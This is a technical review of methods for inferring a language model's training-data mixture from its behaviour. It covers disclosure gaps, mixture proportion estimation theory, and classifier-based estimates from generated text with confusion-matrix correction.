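# Inferring the composition of a model's training data from its behaviour

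## What is being estimated, and what an outsider can see

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it on trillions of words from web pages, computer code, books, scientific papers and other sources, but they rarely publish the proportions. Outside researchers have therefore tried to infer them from what a finished model writes, how well it predicts various kinds of text, and any parts of the model the developer has released.

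In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run at Stanford University. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion for the size of the training data, but only three met the criterion for its breakdown by source, and two for its breakdown by language. A release can fail a criterion and still disclose something. For example, Meta's report on the first Llama model named each source and its sampling proportion, while the later Llama reports gave broad descriptions or proportions for whole categories.

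### How text gets into a model

Before training starts, the developer chooses a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, software feeds the model text token by token and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token better. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. A low loss on a passage means the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually followed.

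Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning and finetuning on examples of good answers, and it turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected material, a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, and finally post-training. The boundaries between the stages are blurred, because the midtraining data already contained instructions with answers and chains of reasoning.

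### The mixture, and what has to be fixed before it means anything

A mixture is a list of shares, one for each source, none of them negative and all adding up to one. A source is one category of training data, such as code or a named dataset; many papers call it a domain. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, give the standard formula. If Pᵢ is the distribution of text within source i and kᵢ is that source's share, the training text follows

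P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ.

The formula describes picking a source at random according to the shares, then picking some text from it. The same training run can give very different values of k depending on the unit, how repeats are treated, the stage of training and how the sources are divided.

A source's training share is usually measured as the fraction of training tokens that come from it, but other units can give very different results. In Olmo 3's main pretraining data, code supplied 6.9% of the tokens and 13.6% of the documents, while academic PDFs supplied 13.6% of the tokens and about 2% of the documents. Code was therefore half as common as academic papers by tokens, but six times as common by documents. Shares measured in bytes differ again, because tokenizers pack more text into a token for some languages than for others. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer used. In *A Sovereign,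 Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) published a source-by-source breakdown for their model Soofi S. They warned that the figures for its two main phases are approximate because they had copied them from the datasets' own pages, whose publishers had used different tokenizers.

Developers run good text through training several times, so a dataset's share of the training tokens depends on whether repeats are counted. Ettinger and colleagues had collected 137 billion tokens of code, 1.5% of their pool, and raised that share to the 6.9% above by repeating the code about three times and discarding much of the web text. In the first phase of Soofi S, one dataset of code from web pages made up 2.6% of the raw tokens and, after three passes, 5.6% of the effective ones. One collection of German web text was repeated 8.4 times. Repetition changes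 the shares this much only when it is uneven, and extra passes over a whole mix leave them roughly as they were. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that Ai2 trained the smaller OLMo 2 models on one pass over their data, the 13-billion-parameter model on 1.2 passes and the largest on 1.5. The count with repeats describes what shaped the weights, but someone listing the works a developer copied would want the count without them.

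The training stage can matter more than either. Web pages made up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens and about 27.5% of its midtraining tokens, but midtraining was so short that the share over both stages is still about 75%. In Soofi S, the later phase was much longer, at around a quarter of all tokens. German rose from 7.2% in the first phase to 15.3% in the second, which gives roughly 9% overall. The developers could truthfully have reported any of these three figures as the German share. Some training methods, as Chen and colleagues describe, adjust the mixture continually in response to the model's losses, so a single list of shares can only be an average.

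The division into sources is the hardest to settle because the categories overlap. Olmo 3's recipe lists mathematical web pages separately from general web text, although both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Most researchers divide text by where it came from, but others, as Chen and colleagues note, sort it by topic. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* that neither division necessarily matches the distinctions a model picks up. They trained a small model on a public collection and plotted the gradients, the changes to the weights that training on each piece of text would produce. Early in training, the gradients for web text, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers formed separate clusters, but these later overlapped. Because the plot is two-dimensional and the model is very small, the result is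 a reason for caution about source labels but does not measure how much information about them survives.

Dividing training data into overlapping categories can make an estimate much less accurate. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimated mixtures from generated text. The recipe of the first Llama model lists both Common Crawl and C4, a filtered subset of Common Crawl. The estimate for the 7-billion-parameter version was 95% accurate with the two merged into one category and 42% accurate with them kept apart. Merging them is sensible, but the score is higher because the estimate no longer has to distinguish C4 from the rest of Common Crawl.

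Fitting one developer's recipe to another's categories can introduce labelling errors that are easy to miss. Luo and colleagues scored Olmo 3 against a list of six sources that includes books and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Their "true" figures for those two, 12.6% and 2.6%, match the shares of academic PDFs and mathematical web pages in a smaller sample mix that Ettinger and colleagues released. The PDFs seem to have been counted as books and the mathematical pages as Stack Exchange. If so, part of the measured error on Olmo 3 comes from mislabelled reference figures. Their method also uses a closed list, which assumes that every source in the training data falls into a category the auditor has named. It assigns any other text to one of the listed categories.

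### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Membership inference means determining whether one particular item, such as a newspaper article, was in the training data. Dataset usage is how much of a given dataset the developer used. The mixture is the share of *all* the training data that each source supplied.

The answers to these questions differ widely for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues had 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks available, and their final mix contained 2.5 billion. The answer to the membership question is therefore probably yes for a Wikipedia article picked at random. The answer to the usage question is about two thirds. Yet Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04% of the training mix. An encyclopedia's publisher and a researcher studying what shaped the model would care about different numbers. Testing many items for membership and adding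 up the results does not give the mixture, because, as Luo and colleagues point out, membership tests work better on some kinds of text than on others.

### Levels of access

An outsider's options depend on what the developer has released. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "closed-weight" for models available only through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Open-weight models are released with their weights. *Puro-2B* (2026) uses "open-recipe" for releases that also include the code and either the training data or instructions for rebuilding it.

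| What is available | What an outsider can obtain from it | Section with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | Samples of what the model writes | Estimating pretraining shares from generated text |
| Token probabilities | The loss on any passage the outsider supplies | Learning the relation from models trained on known mixtures; Measuring how much of a given dataset was used |
| The tokenizer | The record of which characters and word pieces it joined, in order | Reading language and code shares from a tokenizer |
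| The weights | Losses in any quantity, and gradients | The same two as for token probabilities, with no limit on queries |
| The weights, plus those of the base model | The change that post-training made | Estimating what a model was finetuned on |

These levels are not strictly ordered. A developer can publish a tokenizer and keep the model closed, and the tokenizer carries traces of the text used to build it, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Open weights do not guarantee the access in the last row either. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a leading open-weight model, has no released base model.

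An outsider who has only a model's text observes the output share, the fraction of the model's freely generated text that resembles a given source. Luo and colleagues write α for the true training shares and π for the output shares, and their method estimates π. The two may differ even in a base model, because of imperfect training or the settings used to generate text, and post-training can make the difference much larger. Whether the shares can be recovered at all, even from unlimited text, is a separate statistical problem.

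### Scoring an estimate

Suppose the true mixture is 70% web, 20% code and 10% books, and an auditor estimates 60%, 25% and 15%. The absolute errors are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, which sum to 20. Overlap accuracy is one minus half that sum, or 90%. The sum is halved because every point wrongly taken from one source is added to another, so the full sum counts it twice. Mean absolute error is the average error per source, which is 20 divided by 3, or 6.7 points.

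Mean absolute error can mislead when there are many sources, because it shrinks as the number of sources grows. Luo and colleagues tried to recover the shares of 87 programming languages in the training data of StarCoder, a code model. Overlap accuracy was 30%. They also report a mean absolute error of 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, and take it as confirmation that the method still filters out irrelevant categories. But the absolute errors can add up to at most 200 points, so the worst possible mean for 87 sources is 2.3 points, and the reported error is more than three-quarters of that.

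Overlap accuracy has its own weakness, because someone who has never used the model can still score high. Most general-purpose recipes consist largely of web text, so a guess of "all web" earns a score equal to the web share. The table below compares the scores that Luo and colleagues report for three OLMo models with the scores of two guesses made without using the model, calculated from the true shares they list.

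| Model | LLMSurgeon | Guess: all web | Guess: same recipe as OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 81.1% | – |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 95.5% | 84.3% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 76.9% | 87.6% |

The method clearly improves on simple guesses for OLMo-1B. For OLMo-2, it does worse than assuming the training data was all web pages. For OLMo-3, which the researchers had held back to test whether the method generalises, copying the recipe of the oldest model in the family scores slightly higher than the method does, but copying OLMo-2's recipe, arguably the more natural choice, scores only 81.3%. An auditor has to choose which recipe to copy beforehand, so picking the best one afterwards overstates how well guessing works. Even so, these guesses are a much tougher standard than the membership-based methods in Luo and colleagues' main comparison, none of which reaches 50% on OLMo-1B.

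### Models with published recipes

Every score of this kind needs a true recipe to compare against, so the evidence for all these methods comes from the few models whose developers have published one. Luo and colleagues tested eight such models in their main benchmark, with between 1 and 65 billion parameters, including the first Llama models, OLMo-1B and two models from Pythia, a suite that the research group EleutherAI trained on a public collection called the Pile. Researchers also train their own small models on public collections, as Xu and colleagues did with SlimPajama. Nobody outside the company can score an estimate for a closed model, so the estimate's credibility depends on how closely that model resembles the open ones.

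Even an open release may leave an outsider to infer some of the training data's composition. Islam and Zaman classed 14 of the 41 releases they examined as open-source or reproducible, but only three of those 14 met the criterion for a breakdown by source. Recent developers have often disclosed more. Droste and colleagues list every source with its number of passes, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with the data mixtures and a saved copy of the model for each major stage.

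At the start of December 2026, the newest fully documented models were the five in Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as bringing Pythia's approach to a newer generation. They range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the release includes the training data and 1,707 intermediate copies, so a researcher can follow how an estimate changes during training. All five share one three-stage recipe, but pretraining used from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. Each model then received the same 200 billion tokens across the two later stages, which account for about a third of the smallest model's training and under 4% of the largest's. Anyone checking estimates against the suite will therefore have to work out a separate overall mixture for each size.

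## When a mixing proportion can be recovered at all

An auditor who has a large sample from one source, such as a public dataset of code, may be unable to determine that source's share of a base model's training data, because the auditor has no separate sample of everything else in the data. This would be so even if the model's output followed its training mixture exactly and the auditor could generate unlimited text from the model.

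Statisticians call this task mixture proportion estimation. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give its standard form:

F = (1 − k)G + kH.

F is the mixture, H is the known source, G is the unknown remainder and k is the share of H. The auditor has samples from F and H and knows nothing about G. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain, White and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the same problem outside language models, in which a biologist has some confirmed enzymes and a larger set of unclassified proteins, and wants to know what fraction of all the proteins are enzymes.

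### Why the samples do not settle the share

Take some amount δ of the known source, no larger than k, and count it as part of the remainder instead:

Suppose the training data has distribution F = (1 − k)G + kH, where H is a known source, G is an unknown source, and k is the proportion of the data that comes from H. For any δ with 0 < δ ≤ k, the same distribution can also be written as F = (1 − k + δ)G′ + (k − δ)H, where G′ = [(1 − k)G + δH] / (1 − k + δ). The proportion k therefore can't be recovered from F and H alone, without some restriction on G.

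Multiplying this out gives the original F, and G′ is a valid distribution because it is a weighted average of two others. The share k − δ therefore fits as well as k. We cannot distinguish between them with more text, because both produce exactly the same F.

In training data, δ would be text in the remainder that looks just like the known source. An auditor measuring a code dataset's share of the training data cannot distinguish files in that dataset from identical files that reached the model through a web crawl.

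### The largest share that fits

The samples do set a maximum. If the auditor subtracts the known source from the mixture, whatever is left cannot have a negative probability anywhere. Write f(x) and h(x) for the probability of a text x under F and H. Then f(x) − k·h(x) must be at least zero for every x, so k cannot exceed f(x)/h(x) for any text that the known source can produce. The maximal proportion of H in F is

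κ(F|H) = the infimum of f(x)/h(x) over all x with h(x) > 0,

where the infimum is the lowest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, prove this formula, building on a 2010 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott. Jain and colleagues show that every share above zero, up to and including this maximum, fits the data equally well.

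Substituting the formula for F into the ratio gives

κ(F|H) = k + (1 − k)κ(G|H).

The maximum is the true share plus a contribution from any part of the remainder, G, that resembles the known source, H. It equals the true share when κ(G|H) is zero, meaning that G contains no portion of H. Blanchard, Lee and Scott called this condition irreducibility.

For example, suppose every document is a program file, a tutorial or plain prose. The known source H is half program files and half tutorials, and its true share of the training data is 0.4. The table shows what the auditor would see with two different remainders.

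| | Program files | Tutorials | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known source H | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clean remainder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture F with the clean remainder | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Contaminated remainder (one quarter H) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Mixture F with the contaminated remainder | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

With the clean remainder, the ratio f/h is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for program files and 1 for tutorials. The lower value, 0.4, is the known source's correct share of the mixture. With the contaminated remainder, the ratio for program files rises to 0.275/0.5 = 0.55, although the known source's share is still 0.4.

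The auditor cannot tell from the samples whether the remainder is clean, because the first mixture, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), also results from combining 20% of H with 80% of the contaminated remainder. If the auditor finds κ = 0.4, the true share could be 0.4 or 0.2.

An estimate of κ(F|H) is therefore only an upper bound on k. The gap, (1 − k)κ(G|H), matters most for small sources. If a dataset supplies 2% of the training text and a tenth of the remainder is indistinguishable from it, κ is 11.8%, almost six times the true share. An auditor estimating C4's share of the first Llama model's training data would face this problem, because the remainder includes other text from Common Crawl.

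With text from a real model, even the upper bound can fail. It relies on label shift, the assumption that only the shares differ between two samples while the text within each source stays the same. Suppose the remainder is clean and k is 0.4, but the model writes tutorials more often than program files, so its version of H is 30% program files and 70% tutorials. F becomes (0.12, 0.58, 0.3), and the lowest ratio is 0.24, below the true share of 0.4.

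### Why broad sources cause trouble

Irreducibility depends on which source is known. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate this with bell curves. If two curves have the same width but different centres, neither contains any part of the other, because each curve's height relative to the other's falls towards zero in one tail. If one curve is wider, it contains a portion of the narrower one, but the narrower one still contains no part of the wider.

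Zhu and colleagues give a physical example: caesium-137 emits gamma rays in a limited range of energies, while background radiation covers that range and more. Estimates of how much of a detector's reading comes from the caesium tend to be too high, because some of the background radiation falls in the same range.

Web text includes some code, some encyclopedia articles and some scientific writing, so an estimate of the share of one of these narrower sources is likely to be too high whenever the rest of the mixture includes a web crawl. Estimating the share of web text when the rest consists of narrow sources should be easier, because many web pages resemble none of them.

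### Anchor sets and the amount of text needed

An anchor set is a set A of texts that the known source H produces and the remainder G never does, so H(A) > 0 and G(A) = 0. Everything in A must have come from H, so F(A) = kH(A), and the auditor can find k by dividing F(A) by H(A). Program files are an anchor set for the clean remainder in the table.

Having an anchor set is a stronger condition than irreducibility. Two bell curves with equal widths and different centres are irreducible, but the ratio of their densities approaches zero without reaching it. To get a better estimate, an auditor has to look further into the tail, where both samples have few items.

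Blanchard, Lee and Scott devised an estimator that eventually converges to κ(F|H) for any pair of distributions. They also proved that no estimator can guarantee a fixed rate of convergence for all pairs, so however large the sample, the estimate will still be poor for some distributions.

In 2015 Scott showed that the same estimator has a guaranteed rate if there is an anchor set. The error is then at most a constant times √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample and the constant depends on the distributions. Increasing n from 10,000 documents to a million cuts this bound about eightfold. But these guarantees only cover the distance between the estimate and κ(F|H). If the remainder is contaminated, κ(F|H) differs from the true share, and collecting more text doesn't reduce that difference.

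### How the estimators work

Many estimators first train a classifier to tell the known sample from the mixture, which reduces each document to a single score. Jain and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier's score leaves κ unchanged, and that any other summary of the documents leaves it unchanged or raises it. A weak classifier can therefore cause further overestimation. The same estimators can run on other one-dimensional scores, such as those from membership inference.

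In 2008, Elkan and Noto published one of the earliest classifier methods. Suppose the two samples are the same size. The ideal score for a document x is then h(x)/(h(x) + f(x)), the probability that it came from the known sample. If H and G never produce the same text, f(x) equals k·h(x) for every document from H, and each of those documents scores 1/(1 + k). The average score over the known sample is therefore 1/(1 + k), which determines k.

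Any overlap between H and G lowers the average and raises the estimate. With the clean remainder in the table, program files score 0.71 and tutorials 0.5. The average is 0.607, which gives an estimated share of 0.65 when the true share is 0.4. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, point out that this error remains even with unlimited data.

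Using the highest score instead of the average fixes the example, since 0.71 corresponds to a share of 0.4. But a single extreme score is very sensitive to classifier errors. Best Bin Estimation, from *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), is a compromise. For each possible threshold, it divides the fraction of the mixture that scores above the threshold by the fraction of the known sample that does. It adds a penalty that grows as fewer known documents remain above the threshold, then picks the threshold with the lowest total. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses this method to estimate an unknown proportion in medical data.

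Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate k without a classifier. Rearranging the mixture formula gives G = λF + (1 − λ)H, with λ = 1/(1 − k), so the remainder G lies beyond F on the straight line from H through F. Their algorithm moves along this line and measures how far each point is from the nearest valid probability distribution. For the first mixture in the table, the points on the line are (0.5 − 0.3λ, 0.5, 0.3λ). The first number is negative when λ exceeds 5/3, so k can be at most 0.4.

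With real data, the algorithm represents each distribution by an average computed with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. It then finds the point where the distance from the nearest valid distribution starts to rise. The two versions, KM1 and KM2, differ in how steep the rise has to be. Under a condition related to anchor sets, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

AlphaMax, by Jain and colleagues, tries a series of candidate shares, for example from 1% to 99%, and measures how well the best model with each share fits the two samples. The fit should stay level up to κ and then get worse, so the algorithm looks for the sharpest bend. TIcE (Bekker and Davis, 2018) splits the data with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to search for a region where the known source is as concentrated as possible. This amounts to looking for an anchor set.

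### Reducing the bias

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, observe that the popular estimators all assume irreducibility, openly or implicitly. Their method, regrouping, changes the problem so that the condition holds. It copies the documents in the mixture that look most like H into the sample of H. In theory, this moves the part of the remainder that lies in some region A into the known source, which leaves the new remainder with nothing in A and makes A an anchor set.

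The enlarged source includes some text that belonged to G, which introduces a new bias. The maximal proportion becomes k + (1 − k)G(A). For the contaminated remainder in the table, regrouping the program files gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.475, which is still too high, but by half as much as before.

Yao and colleagues tested five estimators on nine real-world datasets, with and without regrouping. They used 800 to 3,200 items at a time and set the copied fraction at 10%. The ROC method in the table below plots how often a classifier accepts items from each sample as its threshold changes, and estimates κ from the slope at the end of the curve.

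| Estimator | Average error, percentage points | With regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaMax | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| KM2 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| KM1 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| ROC | 15.7 | 13.6 |
| Elkan–Noto | 31.1 | 29.7 |

Regrouping improved every average but made some individual results worse. On a banking dataset with 1,600 items, for example, it raised AlphaMax's error from 11.7 to 16.7 points. The Elkan–Noto errors barely fell on most datasets as the samples grew, as one would expect from a method that is wrong even with unlimited data. An auditor of a language model can collect far more than 3,200 documents, but text is much more complicated than these datasets, so the figures are only a rough guide. Even the best average error is larger than the 6.9% share of code in Olmo 3's pretraining data.

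Zhu and colleagues work out what extra knowledge would remove the bias completely. For any region of text that H can produce, the true share is s times the lowest value of f/h in the region, where s is the highest probability, for any text in the region, that a document in the mixture with that text came from H. With the contaminated remainder, program files make up 0.275 of the mixture and program files from H make up 0.2 of it, so s is 0.2/0.275, or about 0.727. Multiplying s by the ratio of 0.55 gives the true share, 0.4.

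Their algorithm randomly discards documents from the mixture, keeping each one with a probability at least as high as the chance that it came from H. It then runs an ordinary estimator on the remaining documents and multiplies the result by the fraction kept. If the auditor overestimates these chances, some bias remains, but in the limit of large samples it is never worse than it would be without discarding.

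The difficulty is finding s. In the radiation example, physicists can calculate a minimum background level for some energies. For training data, an auditor would need to know something like the fraction of program files in the training data that came from one dataset rather than from the web, which is close to the original question. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, say that this quantity is usually unavailable in practice. They also note that regrouping reduces the bias, but the estimate still does not converge to the true share.

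Another approach is to assume more about the distributions themselves. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) restricts the mathematical form of the ratio of their densities, which makes the mixing proportion identifiable. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the assumed form fits the true ratio.

### When samples of every source are available

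All of these difficulties arise because the auditor has no sample of the remainder. Suppose the auditor does have a sample, drawn from the contaminated remainder in the table. The auditor can then measure κ(G|H) directly, find that it is 0.25, and correct for it. The remainder's share is (1 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for H. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) proves that this kind of correction works for two known sources as long as their distributions differ at all.

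With more known sources, the general rule is that every possible list of shares produces a different mixture exactly when no source's distribution is a combination of the others. Mathematicians call such sources linearly independent. To see why the rule holds, suppose two different lists of shares, a and b, gave the same mixture. Subtracting one from the other gives

(a₁ − b₁)P₁ + (a₂ − b₂)P₂ + … + (aₙ − bₙ)Pₙ = 0,

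where at least one of the differences is not zero. Rearranging this expresses one source as a combination of the others. Conversely, if one source is a combination of the others, a developer could use slightly less of it and adjust the other shares to compensate, and the mixture would stay the same.

The weights in such a combination can be negative, which makes the problem easy to overlook. Suppose the sources are English code, English prose, German code and German prose, and an auditor measures only the share of text that is English and the share that is code. An equal mix of English code and German prose is half English and half code, and so is an equal mix of English prose and German code. No source is an average of the others, but on these measurements English code equals English prose plus German code minus German prose.

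The four sources become distinguishable if the auditor measures language and type of text together. The rule therefore applies to the auditor's measurements, and even informative text may fail it when passed through a crude classifier. The usual correction for a classifier's errors uses a confusion matrix whose rows must be independent in the same way.

Even when the shares are uniquely determined, they may be hard to estimate precisely. Suppose a feature appears in 52% of the documents from one source and 50% of those from another. In principle, the feature's frequency in a mixture of the two determines their shares. But an error of one percentage point in measuring that frequency changes the estimated share by 50 points, because the error is divided by the two-point difference between the sources.

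The auditor may also lack a sample from one of the sources. Sanderson and Scott show how to estimate the shares in this case, under the stricter condition that, for each source, no mixture of the others contains any portion of it. The auditor then estimates each known source's share separately and assigns the remainder to the missing source. If the condition fails, the estimates for the known sources are too high, and the missing source looks smaller than it is. The estimates can add up to more than 100%.

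An auditor who uses a closed list of sources avoids this calculation by assuming that the missing source's share is zero. The auditor can partly check that assumption. If no combination of the listed sources reproduces the mixture, either a source is missing from the list or the text within a source has changed. But this check would miss an unlisted source that resembles a combination of listed ones.

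### When the sources themselves are unknown

Sometimes an auditor has several mixtures of the same sources in different proportions, but no sample of any single source. The mixtures might be texts from several models whose developers drew on the same material. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, June 2026) shows that the sources and their shares can sometimes be recovered. The method assumes that each source has some pair of features that are independent within that source, meaning that one gives no information about the other.

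The idea works because mixing sources creates a correlation between features. Suppose two features each appear in 90% of documents from source A and 10% of documents from source B, independently within each source. Both features then appear together in 81% of A's documents and 1% of B's. In an equal mixture, each feature appears in 50% of documents. If the features were independent in the mixture, they would appear together in 25% of documents, but they appear together in 41%.

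Now suppose the auditor has this mixture and another that is 20% A and 80% B, without knowing either proportion. In the second mixture, each feature appears in 26% of documents and both appear in 17%. The auditor can combine the two mixtures using weights that add up to 1, even if one weight is negative. Taking 8/3 of the first and subtracting 5/3 of the second gives 90% for each feature and 81% for both. Since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the features are independent in this combination, which is pure A. Weights of −2/3 and 5/3 give pure B. The auditor can calculate from these two pairs of weights that A makes up 50% of the first mixture and 20% of the second.

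With more sources, Kanamori and colleagues' method requires at least as many mixtures as sources, and the proportions must vary enough to tell the sources apart. The sources must also differ enough on the chosen features. A further condition rules out cases where correlated sources happen to cancel each other out and look independent. With real samples, the algorithm searches for combinations in which the two features are as close to independent as possible.

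Their independence assumption has a clear advantage over irreducibility because the auditor can partly test it. Irreducibility is a claim about the remainder, which nobody has observed, so in general the data cannot confirm or refute it. For example, the first mixture in the table fits both a clean remainder with k = 0.4 and a contaminated one with k = 0.2. Independence is a property of a combination that the auditor has constructed, so the auditor can test it on held-out samples. Failing the test rules that combination out, but passing it does not prove that the real sources have independent features.

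Kanamori and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on flow cytometry, a technique for measuring individual cells, so its accuracy on language models is unknown. Hirose and colleagues, who use a similar assumption for mixtures of two sources, note that independent features are a common assumption in text classification and spam filtering. But independence seems doubtful for the broad sources in a training mixture. Code is itself a mixture of programming languages, so a feature typical of Python tends to appear alongside other features of Python. The recovered sources are also unlabelled, so an auditor would still need some labelled text to work out which one was code.

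## Estimating pretraining shares from generated text

An auditor who has labelled samples of every source can try to estimate a model's training mixture using only the text the model writes. The auditor has a base model write thousands of texts with as little prompting as possible. A classifier then assigns each text to a source, and the auditor corrects the totals for the classifier's known errors. The corrected totals estimate each source's share of the output, which the auditor uses as an estimate of its share of the training data.

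Base models suit this kind of estimate because pretraining trains a model to match the distribution of its training text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) tested this using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Base models had about the same perplexity on human dialogue as on their own generated text. Instruction-tuned models had far lower perplexity on their own text than on human text, so post-training had moved their output away from human writing. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes a practical obstacle to sampling from instruction-tuned models, which tend to offer help when prompted with a single random word.

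### What makes a source recognisable

Sources as different as code and encyclopedia articles are easy to tell apart. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier on six sources from RedPajama, an open reproduction of the first Llama model's training data. The classifier identified the right source 98.25% of the time.

Datasets filtered from the same web crawl are a harder test. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all consist of Common Crawl pages, and their makers used similar rules to remove duplicates, low-quality pages and unwanted languages. The classifier still identified the dataset for 74.8% of unseen texts, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. With five web datasets, it identified 60.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. Two machine learning researchers who studied examples from C4 and FineWeb averaged 63% accuracy at telling them apart, while the classifier reached about 88%.

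Mansour and Heckel tested which features of a text reveal whether it came from C4 or FineWeb. They altered the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier each time to identify the source, a task on which random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Change to the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| A language model rewrites each sentence and keeps the layout | 83.2% |
| A language model rewrites the text more freely | 79.5% |
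| A language model rewrites the text with little formatting | 66.0% |
| A program removes line breaks, lists and special characters | 72.4% |
| Only the number of times each word appears remains | 63.5% |

Layout matters a great deal, but no single feature explains the results. Some traces come from the software that prepared the data. The program that extracted the text for DCLM-Baseline, another web dataset, often put line breaks between sentences, and the classifier could separate that dataset from any of the other six with at least 97% accuracy. Other traces come from the choice of pages. FineWeb-Edu contains an unusual amount of science because its makers selected educational pages.

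This sensitivity can also be a problem for an auditor, because a classifier trained to recognise one developer's web text partly learns how that developer cleaned it. If another developer cleaned the same pages differently, the classifier's error rates on them could also differ.

### From training text to generated text

The method also depends on these traces surviving training. Mansour and Heckel tested this on three base models, each trained on a single web dataset: RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu. They generated 8,192 texts from each model, starting each text from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets identified the correct dataset for 89.15% of the generated texts, almost the same as its 89.76% accuracy on real text.

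The generated texts still differed from the real ones. Mansour and Heckel trained classifiers to distinguish each dataset from its model's imitation of it, and the classifiers were right about 90% of the time. Label shift, the assumption that the text within each source stays the same, is therefore strictly false. But the correction for classifier errors only requires the source classifier to make the same errors on generated text as on real text. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both, which suggests that this was roughly true here, although an average can hide changes in which sources it confuses.

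They then tried to estimate mixtures, using two models from *SlimPajama-DC* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023). Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 330 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a deduplicated version of RedPajama. The true shares were as follows.

| Source | Four-source model | Seven-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 75.8% | 52.2% |
| C4 | – | 26.7% |
| Code from GitHub | 9.1% | 5.2% |
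| Books | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | – | 4.6% |
| Stack Exchange | – | 3.3% |

Mansour and Heckel generated 2,048 texts from each model, each starting from a random token, and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. They estimated the shares from these counts without correcting them. They show the estimates only in a chart and describe them as close to the true shares for most sources. For the seven-source model, the classifier mistook some Common Crawl text for C4.

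They also ran the seven-way classifier on text from the four-source model. It classified almost none of the text as arXiv or Stack Exchange, which were not in that model's training data, but it again misclassified some Common Crawl text as C4.

These conditions were favourable because the classifier was trained on the same datasets as the models, which an auditor of a closed model could not arrange. With 2,048 texts, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points for a source with an 8% share and 1.9 points for one with a 76% share.

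### Correcting the counts

Suppose the auditor runs the classifier on labelled text and records Cᵢⱼ, the average probability that it gives to source j when the text really comes from source i. These numbers form a confusion matrix, and each row adds up to one. If πᵢ is the output share of source i, the classifier's average prediction for source j over all the generated text should be

p̄ⱼ = π₁C₁ⱼ + π₂C₂ⱼ + … + πₙCₙⱼ.

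For all the sources together, this is p̄ = Cᵀπ, where Cᵀ is the confusion matrix C with its rows and columns swapped. The auditor has measured p̄ and C, so only the shares π are unknown.

For example, suppose there are two sources, code and prose, and the true share of code is 70%. The classifier gives code an average probability of 0.9 on real code and 0.2 on prose, so the rows of the matrix are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The average prediction for code is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The auditor corrects for the classifier's errors by calculating (0.69 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.7, which is the true share.

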